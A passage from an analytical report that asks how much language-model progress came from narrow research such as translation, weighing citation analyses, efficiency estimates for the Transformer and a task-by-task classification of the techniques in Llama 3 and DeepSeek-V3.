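Li and colleagues assigned papers to branches by conference. The Transformer paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so it counts as machine learning even though its main experiments were in translation. Faster R-CNN, a widely used method for finding objects in photographs, appeared there too. Both are among the five most-cited machine-learning papers in the data. When a vision researcher cites Faster R-CNN, the citation counts as vision borrowing from machine learning, although the paper is about a vision task. If Li and colleagues had sorted papers by stated task, some of the apparent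 flow from general to narrow research would have counted as flow within narrow research or from narrow to general.

The low figure for machine-learning papers citing other branches has the same weakness. When narrow work is good enough to interest the wider field, researchers often send it to a general conference, where it no longer counts as narrow.

### Following chains of citations

A citation flow count includes only direct citations. A paper about a new language model might cite a model from three years earlier but not the 2017 translation research that introduced the transformer, in which case translation research gets no credit.

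Main path analysis, which Hummon and Doreian introduced in 1989, follows whole chains of citations. According to *Order in Innovation* (2023), the first such study traced the advances that led to the discovery of DNA's structure. The analyst maps every route through the network from the oldest paper to the newest and weights each citation by the number of routes that include it. If W routes lead from the oldest paper to the cited paper, and X routes lead from the citing paper to the newest, the weight is W × X. In an example from *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025), two routes lead into a citation and two lead out, so its weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The main path is the chain with the highest total weight.

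An analyst could use the method to see whether most citation routes from early neural networks to a current language model pass through translation papers. Deleting all the translation papers and counting the remaining routes would come closer to answering the counterfactual question than any flow count, but a surviving chain of citations wouldn't prove that engineers could have reached the same design by following it.

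Main-path analysis suits some histories better than others. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) notes that a main path can be expected in a field that does not build much on others. *Tracing technological development trajectories* (2016) adds that a single path is realistic for fields with a narrow outcome. Language models fit neither description, since they combine parts from several fields.

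Price and Evans tested several ways of choosing a single path on more than twenty real networks and called all the resulting paths "seriously flawed", because each leaves out many papers of similar importance. They recommend keeping every paper on any of the longest chains. This would help with a model that has many ancestors, but a citation can still get a high weight only because it lies in an area where many papers cite one another.

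### What a reference stands for

All these methods treat a reference as a sign of influence, but the cited work may have supplied a working part of the new technique, inspired it, or been cited only as a courtesy.

Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, try to separate some of these uses by looking at what else a paper cites when it cites an older work. They call the reference foundational if the paper also cites many of the later papers that built on the older work, and extensional if it mostly cites the older work's own sources. If it cites neither, they call the reference generalizing, because the citing researchers seem to have taken the older work out of its original setting.

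They illustrate this with the Transformer paper's reference list. The reference to the LSTM is foundational because Vaswani and colleagues discuss the LSTM and many of its extensions in their introduction. The reference to layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, is generalizing. The Transformer uses layer normalization, but the paper mentions it only briefly. The reference to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples, is a borderline case that counts as generalizing under a slightly looser rule.

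The Transformer was designed to replace networks like the LSTM. An analyst who gave foundational references the most weight would therefore give the LSTM, which Vaswani and colleagues abandoned, more credit than a component they used. The LSTM may still deserve credit, because its slowness was a problem they wanted to solve, but that is a different kind of contribution from supplying a component.

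Fang and Evans checked their categories against other data on why researchers cite. Generalizing references were the most likely to cite something that the new paper used. In about 3.2 million full texts, researchers mentioned these works 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.59 times for foundational references and 1.82 for extensional ones. Counting mentions instead of references would therefore tend to undervalue the works that researchers use.

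The categories cannot reliably separate work that researchers use from work they cite out of courtesy, since they may mention either kind once and cite nothing related to it. References to work they use should appear mostly in the methods section, but only 12.1 per cent of generalizing references are there, slightly less than the 13.4 per cent of foundational ones.

Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, instead label the links between papers. Their software searches 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning for sentences in which researchers, for example, admit a limitation or propose future work, then looks for papers that responded. About a third of the 573,126 links join a paper to one that addressed its limitations, and 1.5 per cent are disputes.

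When three people checked a sample of the labels, a majority agreed with about 80 per cent of them. But the software makes the links partly by matching similar wording, so the links are weaker evidence of contact than citations. The labels show how one paper responds to another, which a plain count cannot, but they don't record why anyone wanted the problem solved.

### A major shift that the scores missed

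If citations were a good measure of influence, they ought at least to register the move to Transformers. Researchers often look for such turning points with a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its predecessors. Let a be the number of later papers that cite only the work, b the number that cite both the work and its predecessors, and c the number that cite only the predecessors. The score is

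D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

and runs from −1 to 1. With invented values of 60, 40 and 900, it is 20 / 1,000, or 0.02. A large c can therefore push the score of an important paper close to zero.

*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) tested three versions of the score on language research from 2013 to 2022. Over that period the share of papers using recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, peaked at 43 per cent and then fell to 7, while the Transformer's share rose from zero to 47 per cent. Yet all three scores stayed near zero. One version leaves out c, the number of papers citing only the predecessors, so a large c cannot be the whole explanation. The paper that brought attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, into machine translation scored only 0.10. The paper introducing BERT, an influential early language model based on the Transformer, scored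 −0.06.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues could not score the Transformer paper because OpenAlex, the free database they used, has no clean single record from which to count its citations. Li and colleagues, using the same database, count about 21,000 citations for the paper but warn that OpenAlex may undercount works that exist in several versions. Any citation study based on these records would be least reliable for the Transformer paper, which matters most to the answer.

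Ustyuzhanin and colleagues had more success with the text of the papers. They had a language model read abstracts and judge whether each paper assumed that recurrent networks were the right approach. The share of papers making that assumption peaked in early 2016 and then collapsed, so the change was visible more than a year before the Transformer appeared. They have tried the method on only two shifts, both ones they already knew to be important.

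Citations have also become more concentrated. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured citation inequality across 7.2 million computer-science papers on a scale from 0 (every paper is cited equally) to 1. Inequality rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017. This concentration makes a field's citation total more sensitive to a single wrong label or broken record. Lu and colleagues also conclude that citation data do not reliably show which line of research will start the next breakthrough. A government that wanted to permit only narrow research unlikely to advance general AI could not use citations to identify it in advance.

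### Whether citations can separate aims

Citations alone do not show whether research was aimed at general AI. Suppose two teams develop the same translation method, one to improve a translation product and the other as a step toward general AI. Both would cite the same earlier work, and later researchers would have the same reasons to cite either. An analyst therefore has to determine each team's aim with one of the three tests of aim.

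Citations are more useful for tracking large changes in whose work researchers read. A classifier that is wrong 14 per cent of the time is unlikely to have produced the whole decline of linguistics in language research. Citations can also show that one paper drew on another. The reference to layer normalization shows that Vaswani and colleagues took it from earlier work. Resemblance alone would not rule out two groups inventing the same method independently.

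Because citations are concentrated in relatively few papers, a better study would take fairly little work. Someone could read a few hundred of the most-cited papers, label each by stated task, institution and ambition, and calculate the share of references that go to narrow research once under each label. The spread among the three results would show how much the share depends on the definition of aim. All three would still measure acknowledgements rather than progress.

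## Machine translation and the Transformer

Measuring progress, rather than counting acknowledgements, requires tracing an idea into working models and finding out how much computation it saved. The Transformer is the most important case because it accounts for more of the measured gain in efficiency than any other idea. Its history begins three years before the 2017 paper, with a problem in translating long sentences.

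### Attention

In 2014 researchers had just begun to build translation programs from two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, read a sentence one word at a time and updated a list of numbers, its state, after each word. The second, the decoder, wrote the translation from the encoder's final state alone. That state was the same size for a sentence of 50 words as for a sentence of five, and the programs translated long sentences poorly.

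Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was the cause. They kept the encoder's state at every word and gave the decoder a new mixture of those states for each word it wrote. If hⱼ is the state at the j-th word of the original, the mixture for the i-th word of the translation is

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₙhₙ

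The weights α are positive and add up to 1. A small network, trained together with the rest, sets them by scoring how relevant each original word is to the next word of the translation. This weighting is called attention. To translate "the man" into French, for example, the program has to choose between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* based on the noun. It puts weight on both English words and produces *l'homme*.

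Bahdanau and colleagues tested attention on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. An established system that didn't rely on neural networks scored 33.3, although the new program was slightly ahead on sentences without rare words.

Attention is a clearer example of narrow research than the Transformer. Its stated task was translation, and Canadian public research bodies supported the work. The researchers called it a "promising step toward better machine translation" and toward understanding natural language, a broader goal but still well short of general AI. The program scores every original word for every translated word. This takes little computation for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but the researchers warned that the amount of computation might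 limit the method's use on other tasks.

### How the Transformer works

Bahdanau's program still used recurrent networks, which compute each state from the one before. The network therefore can't compute the state at the hundredth word until it has computed the previous 99, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused.

Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent networks and used attention within each sentence as well as between the original and its translation. For every word, the Transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to decide how much weight each word should get, then uses those weights to mix the values. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the calculation is

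Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here QKᵀ contains the score for every pair of words, and dₖ is the length of each query and key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose a sentence has three words, dₖ is 64, and one word's query scores 16, 8 and 0 against the three keys. Dividing by √64 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The word's new representation is the average of the three values using these weights. Without the division, the first word would get more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights make training difficult, because small adjustments to the network then have almost no effect.

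In each layer, the Transformer calculates its result for a word without needing that layer's result for the previous word, so a GPU can process the whole sentence at once. During training the correct translation is already known, so the network can also predict all of its words at once, with a mask that hides the words after each position. It has to work word by word only when it writes a new translation. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the designers added a signal for each word's position.

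The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sentence's length. For n words, each represented by d numbers, a layer of attention takes roughly n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With d at 512, a 50-word sentence needs about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. For a 5,000-word document, attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence. Translation was therefore a good place to try the design because its inputs are short, and researchers who had started with whole books might have rejected it.

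Several parts of the Transformer came from other research. Residual connections came from image recognition, where He, Zhang and colleagues introduced them to train very deep networks. If a layer turns input x into F(x), a residual connection passes on x + F(x), so the layer only has to learn a correction to x, and information can pass through many layers without being lost. The Transformer has a residual connection around every attention block, followed by layer normalization. Modern language models still use both in some form, along with many other borrowed techniques.

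### From translation to general language models

Vaswani and colleagues also wanted to handle longer inputs by restricting attention to nearby words. They hoped to make "generation less sequential", but most chatbots still write one word or part of a word at a time.

Turning the Transformer into a language model mostly meant removing the encoder. A translation program needs an encoder to process the original sentence, but a program that continues a text can use the decoder alone. The mask already made the decoder predict each word from the words before it, so it could be trained on any text, without translations. OpenAI, a company founded to build general AI, scaled up this decoder-only version in GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).

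*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that larger models and more training text accounted for about 93 per cent of the improvement in prediction between an early decoder-only Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, and better methods for about 7 per cent. So the people who were, by any test, aiming at general AI contributed mainly scale at this stage. But deciding to spend that much on a design from translation was itself an important idea, and this breakdown includes it under computation and data.

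### Measuring the gain

Ho and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of overall progress in methods. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which prediction error depends on the model's size, the amount of training text and the date. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over the whole period, that trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but this figure is an extrapolation because no two models in their data differed by that much.

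They credited the Transformer with a 7.2-fold gain (plausible range 3.3 to 46). On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20 per cent of the total, compared with 72 per cent in the later study by Gundlach and colleagues.

The difference arises mainly because Ho and colleagues' formula gives the Transformer nearly the same advantage at every scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains that if the advantage actually grows with scale, a formula based on dates can count the effect of larger models as an improvement in methods. If nobody had had a new idea between 2018 and 2025, but larger models had increased the Transformer's lead over older networks tenfold, the formula would record a tenfold improvement in methods during those years.

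Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training their own models. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time to measure how much computation it saves. They used a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalization before each block of the network instead of after it. A newer method of adjusting the parameters saved 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word positions saved 1.44-fold.

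Four changes made since 2017 should together have improved efficiency 3.55-fold, but reversing all four at once reduced it only 1.33-fold, another case of the overlap described earlier. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

The ablations left nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. As training computation, C, increased, the part of the prediction error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.089 for Transformers with 2017-style components. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^1.33. The ratio of the two, which is the Transformer's advantage, grows as C^0.33, so it slightly more than doubles with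 each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352, if developers divide computation between model size and training text as OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020. Under that recommendation, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. This change reduces the computation needed by another factor of 3.7.

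| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else tested or taken from other studies | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for about 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 (ln 352 / ln 3,360). Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues' total has changed between versions of their paper, which ICML accepted for its 2026 conference, and the abstract on the ICML website still gives the earlier total of 6,930.

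### Dividing the credit by aim

Gundlach and colleagues do not say which of these gains came from research aimed at general AI, so the classification below is this report's own, calculated from their figures.

If we classify research by its stated task, the Transformer paper counts as narrow but rebalancing does not, because OpenAI and DeepMind were studying how to train general language models. Narrow work's share is therefore at least 72 per cent, and would be 84 per cent if all the smaller improvements also came from narrow work.

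If we classify research by the institution that produced it, the answer depends on how we describe Google Brain, the research group where several of the Transformer's designers worked. If we count it as a laboratory working toward general AI because it studied neural networks for their own sake, the 72 per cent counts as progress from research aimed at general AI. The narrow share is then at most 12 per cent, and close to zero if the smaller improvements also came from such laboratories. The 72 per cent counts the same way if we classify research by ambition and treat the paper's broader plans as aiming at general AI.

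Zero is too low, however, because the 352-fold gain came from more than one paper. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with an LSTM that had no attention, so part of the gain belongs to Bahdanau and colleagues, whose work was narrow by all three tests. Another part belongs to the image researchers who developed residual connections. Nobody has measured each group's share, but relabelling the Transformer paper does not change what the earlier researchers were trying to do.

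The gain from growth raises a similar problem. At 2017 levels of computation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold. That advantage grew because companies trained larger models, mostly with general AI in mind. Crediting translation research with only the 77-fold gain would reduce its share from 72 to about 53 per cent. This comparison is rough because the 77-fold figure is for a Transformer with modern components.

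### Testing the 72 per cent

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. Epoch AI's newsletter objected that an earlier version of the study was "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The current version extends the LSTM's curve about as far, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error at the far end.

Gundlach and colleagues checked this by making the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the curve fixed at a scale they had measured. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The Transformer's share varies much less, from 64 to 78 per cent if the other gains stay the same, because its contribution shrinks when the total does. In a harsher test, which also changes the predictions for small models, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold and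 the share from about 20 to 85 per cent. That test is less realistic, since it contradicts errors the team had already measured. It is reasonable to conclude that the Transformer was the largest single gain in the study, but the exact figure of 352 is unreliable.

The comparison may also have understated what LSTMs can do. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Other features of the comparison favour the LSTM. The experiments used passages only 128 word-pieces long, and Transformers probably do better on longer ones. They also measured total arithmetic, which is the same whether a machine does it in sequence or all at once. The 352-fold gain therefore excludes any benefit from training in parallel, which was one of the main reasons for the Transformer's design.

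Another objection is that much of the progress credited to methods came from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Their designs are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to more training text, much of it written or generated to resemble the tasks people use to test models. He argues mainly from experience and proposes settling the question by training old and new designs, each on both old and new text.

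Patel and Han later ran an experiment of this kind and found the 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from model recipes described earlier. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a Transformer, so they did not test the switch to the Transformer that dominates Gundlach and colleagues' total. The two results are compatible because Patel and Han mostly measured gains made after that switch.

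Gundlach and colleagues left gains from better data out of their total. If we multiply their 3,360-fold gain by the 12-fold gain from better data that Patel and Han found, the Transformer's share falls from 72 to 55 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different scales, tests and years. The share would be higher if filtering text helps large models less than small ones, as Patel and Han think it might. It would be lower if text written by paid experts or generated by other models, which Patel and Han did not test, adds a lot.

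The people who filtered this text were mostly trying to improve general language models, so the data objection lowers the share of progress credited to narrow research, whichever test of aim is used. It also suggests that this share has been falling since 2019, because translation's large contribution came earlier and much of the later progress came from data.

### If nobody had written the 2017 paper

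Several groups were close to the Transformer, so it might have come soon even without the 2017 paper. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and noted that its model was "trivially parallelizable". Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote it, later proposed the central idea of the Transformer.

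A team at Facebook was replacing recurrence in translation with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours and had long been standard in image recognition. Gehring, Auli and colleagues rebuilt the encoder this way in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016). In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* did the same for the decoder. Its model trained in parallel and had residual connections, a signal for word position, and attention in every decoder layer.

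The main thing the convolutional model lacked was attention between words of the same sentence. A convolution reaches only a few words to either side, so connecting distant words takes many layers. Six layers that each combine five words cover 25 words. The Transformer connects any two words in a single layer.

Vaswani and colleagues compared these programs on the same English-to-German test.

| Program | BLEU score | Training computation (FLOP) |
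|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM with attention, 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Facebook's convolutional program, May 2017 | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Smaller Transformer, June 2017 | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The smaller Transformer scored higher than Facebook's convolutional program with about a third of the computation, so it was at least three times as efficient, and probably more. That comparison is a better guide to what the paper changed than the 352-fold gain, because without the Transformer the field would have gone on improving convolutional programs rather than staying with LSTMs. Nobody knows how the gap between Transformers and convolutional programs would have grown at the scale of GPT-3.

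*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives another reason to expect a short delay. If a design's advantage grows with computation, it becomes easier to notice as computers improve. By 2026 even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so somebody would have noticed the difference.

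This argument assumes that computation would have grown as it did even without the Transformer. Companies bought so many chips partly because Transformers kept improving with size, and they might have spent less without such a design. Gundlach and colleagues add that ideas of this kind can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers may abandon them too early. Still, almost every component was already in use by mid-2017, so a delay of a year or two seems more likely than one of ten years.

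Removing all translation research would have had a much larger effect than removing one paper. The Facebook program, Google's LSTM and Bahdanau's attention all came from translation, so the rival projects that would probably have made up for the loss of one paper quickly would have been missing too. Researchers might still have developed attention through other work. In 2013 Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism to generate handwriting, although it could only move forward through the text, and translation often has to reorder words. But handwriting generation is also a narrow task. Stopping one narrow project would probably have changed little, while stopping all narrow work on language might have delayed general language models by years.

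### Benchmarks as a contribution

Researchers could compare the Transformer with its rivals because all the teams used the same public test. Translation researchers held an annual contest with shared texts, including the proceedings of the European Parliament and the United Nations, which exist in several languages for reasons unrelated to AI.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that such tests are a major reason deep learning succeeded. In their account, early AI researchers mostly set their own goals, and funders lost patience when progress stalled in the 1980s. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then began judging projects by their scores on shared tasks of military or commercial interest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise credits DARPA with making this approach standard and helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine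 learning.

Neural networks did well under this system because their scores rise fairly reliably with more data and computation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises the argument that several rival methods faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014, partly because the tests rewarded little besides accuracy. If Koch and Peterson are right, narrow research gave general AI both methods and a way of choosing between them. Neither an attribution share nor a list of components would include that way of choosing.

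The history of these tests cannot show how neural networks would have done without them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says many colleagues looked down on deep learning until it produced striking results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. He thinks that without such tests the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it.

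Koch and Peterson also warn that when researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the top score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". The tests that helped researchers recognise the Transformer's value may since have discouraged them from looking for something better.

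## The 36 techniques inside Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

The Transformer is only one of dozens of published techniques in a modern language model, and a list of the others can show whether they also came from narrow research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two leading 2024 models that anyone can download. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know how much computation it takes to develop such techniques, so the list records that amount for each one but not what its inventors were aiming at.

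### How Barnett made the list

Both models were among the best open ones of their time, and their developers described them in detail. Because each model builds on earlier versions, Barnett searched the reports on three generations of Llama and two of DeepSeek. A technique qualified if the developers used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. Barnett then found the paper that introduced each technique, added up the computation used in its experiments, and noted whether the paper came from a company or a university.

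| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | The Transformer |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Byte-pair encoding |
| Efficiencies (cheaper calculation) | 7 | Warp specialization |
| Scaling laws | 2 | DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and text |
| Scaling training (spreading it over many chips) | 9 | GPipe |
| Training | 6 | AdamW |

Companies produced 29 of the 36 techniques and universities produced 7. This split is a poor guide to which techniques came from research aimed at general AI, because the 29 include work by the chipmaker Nvidia as well as by laboratories trying to build general AI. Sorting the techniques by aim requires reading each paper to find its purpose. An earlier catalogue, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), also traced techniques in language models to their first paper and the organisation behind it.

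### Techniques from translation

In 2015 a neural translation program typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and used a dictionary for any others. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) found that 56 of 100 rare words in their German training text were compounds and 21 were names, which a program could often translate piece by piece. To choose the pieces, they adapted byte-pair encoding, a 1994 method for compressing data.

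The method starts with single letters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats. Suppose a text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters *e* and *s* appear side by side nine times, and no pair is more common, so they become *es*. The next merge produces *est*, and later ones produce *lo* and then *low*. The method can then represent "lowest", which isn't in the text, as *low* followed by *est*.

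Byte-pair encoding raised BLEU scores by up to 1.1 points for English to German translation and 1.3 for English to Russian, compared with looking up rare words in a dictionary. Language models also need a way to handle rare words, since they must process any text with a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 used a version of the method that starts from bytes instead of letters, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also use byte-pair encoding.

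Byte-pair encoding is a clear case of narrow research, but its counterfactual effect was probably small. Sennrich and colleagues also tried keeping the 50,000 most common words whole and splitting the rest into pairs of letters. With eight models combined, this method scored 25.3 on English-to-German translation, against 24.7 for the better version of byte-pair encoding. It could not write every possible word, a real disadvantage, but developers of language models could have started from it if byte-pair encoding had not existed.

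*SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) presented free software, developed at Google, for byte-pair encoding and a similar method. Earlier tools needed text that was already divided into words, which is awkward for Japanese and Chinese because they don't put spaces between words. SentencePiece treats a space as one more character, so it can work on raw text in any language. Kudo and Richardson tested it on translation between English and Japanese. Developers then used it for language models trained on many languages, for the same reason it had suited translation. It handles text with and without spaces in the same way, according to *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022).

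Rico Sennrich also co-wrote the paper that introduced RMSNorm, another technique on the list. Ordinary layer normalization subtracts the average from the numbers in a layer, then divides them by their spread. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) skipped the subtraction and divided by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared number. Accuracy stayed about the same, and running time fell by 7 to 64 per cent depending on the model. They tested the technique first on translation, but also on image classification, matching pictures to captions, and answering questions. They described their problem as training neural networks efficiently, so it is doubtful whether RMSNorm should count as narrow.

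### Techniques from image recognition and combustion chemistry

AdamW is a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. It corrects a flaw in an older method, Adam, which divides each parameter's adjustment by the typical size of its recent gradients, the signals that show how to reduce the error. Developers often combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and discourages the network from memorising its examples. Common software did this by adding the shrinkage to the gradient, so Adam divided the shrinkage too. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two updates are

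Adam: θ ← θ − η(m + λθ) / √v

AdamW: θ ← θ − ηm / √v − ηλθ

Here θ is the parameter, m the average of its recent gradients, √v their typical size, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. Suppose λ is 0.1, η is 0.001, and two parameters both equal 1 but have typical gradients of 0.1 and 10. Adam's decay shrinks the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.00001, an unintended hundredfold difference. AdamW's decay shrinks both by 0.0001.

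Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* because Adam did worse than simpler methods at classifying images. AdamW reduced the error on their image tests by 15 per cent relative to Adam. They tested it only on small images and warned that the results needed checking on other tasks. Others soon did that, including OpenAI researchers who used AdamW to train the first GPT model in 2018. Loshchilov and Hutter's stated task was narrow, but they also had a general aim, which was to spare people from choosing a different training method for each problem.

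*GPipe* is similarly hard to classify. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) wanted to train networks too large for one chip, so they gave each chip a consecutive group of layers. If a whole batch passes through the chips in turn, all but one sit idle at any time. GPipe cuts the batch into smaller pieces, so one chip can start on the second piece while the next chip handles the first. With K chips and M pieces, the share of time the chips sit idle is roughly (K − 1) / (M + K − 1). For four chips, it falls from 75 per cent with one piece to 16 per cent with 16 pieces.

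Huang and colleagues said they wanted a method that worked for any task, and they demonstrated theirs on image classification and translation. Their largest translation model covered more than 100 languages and had six billion parameters, four times as many as GPT-2. So translation researchers were working on scale as well as network design.

A GPU runs its threads, which are separate streams of instructions, in groups of 32 called warps, and normally every warp runs the same code. Warp specialization gives warps different jobs. Some can fetch data from memory while others do arithmetic, so the arithmetic units spend less time waiting. Barnett traces the technique to Singe, a compiler that Bauer, Treichler and Aiken published in 2014 to produce fast GPU code for combustion chemistry. Ten years later, DeepSeek used it to manage data traffic between chips while training V3.

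Modern GPUs have made warp specialization more useful. *Tawa* (Chen, Gaburov and colleagues, 2025) explains that these chips have separate units that can work at the same time, and that warp specialization is the key to using them fully. It is hard to write by hand, so both Tawa and PyTorch now automate it. Because it is so useful on this hardware, engineers would probably have arrived at it without the chemists. Combustion chemistry is also outside machine learning, so Singe belongs with graphics engineering in the wider total of work not aimed at general AI.

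### Sorting the list by task

The classification below is this report's own. Narrow techniques come from papers about one task or field. General techniques change the design, data or training of language models, or of neural networks for many tasks. Infrastructure makes the calculations more efficient or spreads them over more chips. The classification relies on the text of the papers for the borderline cases discussed above, and on titles for most of the others, since those titles usually name language models or large-scale training.

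| Class | Number | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | Transformer, byte-pair encoding, SentencePiece |
| Narrow or general | 4 | AdamW, RMSNorm, rotary position embedding, DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle training |
| Narrow or infrastructure | 2 | GPipe, warp specialization |
| General | 13 | Including SwiGLU, DeepSeek's mixture of experts and both scaling laws |
| Infrastructure | 14 | Including FlashAttention, number formats that use fewer bits, and most methods for dividing work between chips |

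Rotary position embedding gives a Transformer the position of each word. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a survey, describes tests of it on translation and on training a general language model, so it is unclear whether the research behind it was aimed at general AI. Fill-in-the-middle training trains a model to supply a missing passage. DeepSeek tested it in a model built only for programming, although the company's wider goal is general AI.

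Between 3 and 9 of the 36 techniques, or 8 to 25 per cent, therefore came from narrow research. If we classified techniques by the researchers' ambitions instead, only byte-pair encoding and SentencePiece would clearly count as narrow, because Vaswani and colleagues had broader plans for the Transformer.

These shares look small beside the 72 per cent of measured efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues credit to the switch to the Transformer. The Transformer counts as one technique here, and so does SwiGLU, which changes the calculation inside each layer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many such changes in models of equal size. GeGLU, which is closely related to SwiGLU, lowered the final prediction error from 1.865 to 1.807, another change left it unchanged, and a third raised it to 1.967. These differences are small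 compared with the effect of replacing one kind of network with another.

Narrow techniques are also more common among the parts that both models share. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 share five of the listed techniques: the Transformer, byte-pair encoding, AdamW, rotary position embedding, and ZeRO, which saves memory when many chips train one model. Four of these are narrow or doubtful, compared with five of the other 31. Age explains part of this, since all five shared techniques date from 2021 or earlier and have had time to spread. Still, the narrow techniques seem to be among the more basic parts.

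### What the count leaves out

The list traces each technique back to the paper that introduced it, but not to the earlier work that paper built on. Attention and residual connections, which came from research on translation and image recognition, have no separate entries because they are counted as part of the Transformer. Giving each an entry would raise the number of clearly narrow techniques from three to five. Newer work often has several entries, including two for predicting more than one word at a time.

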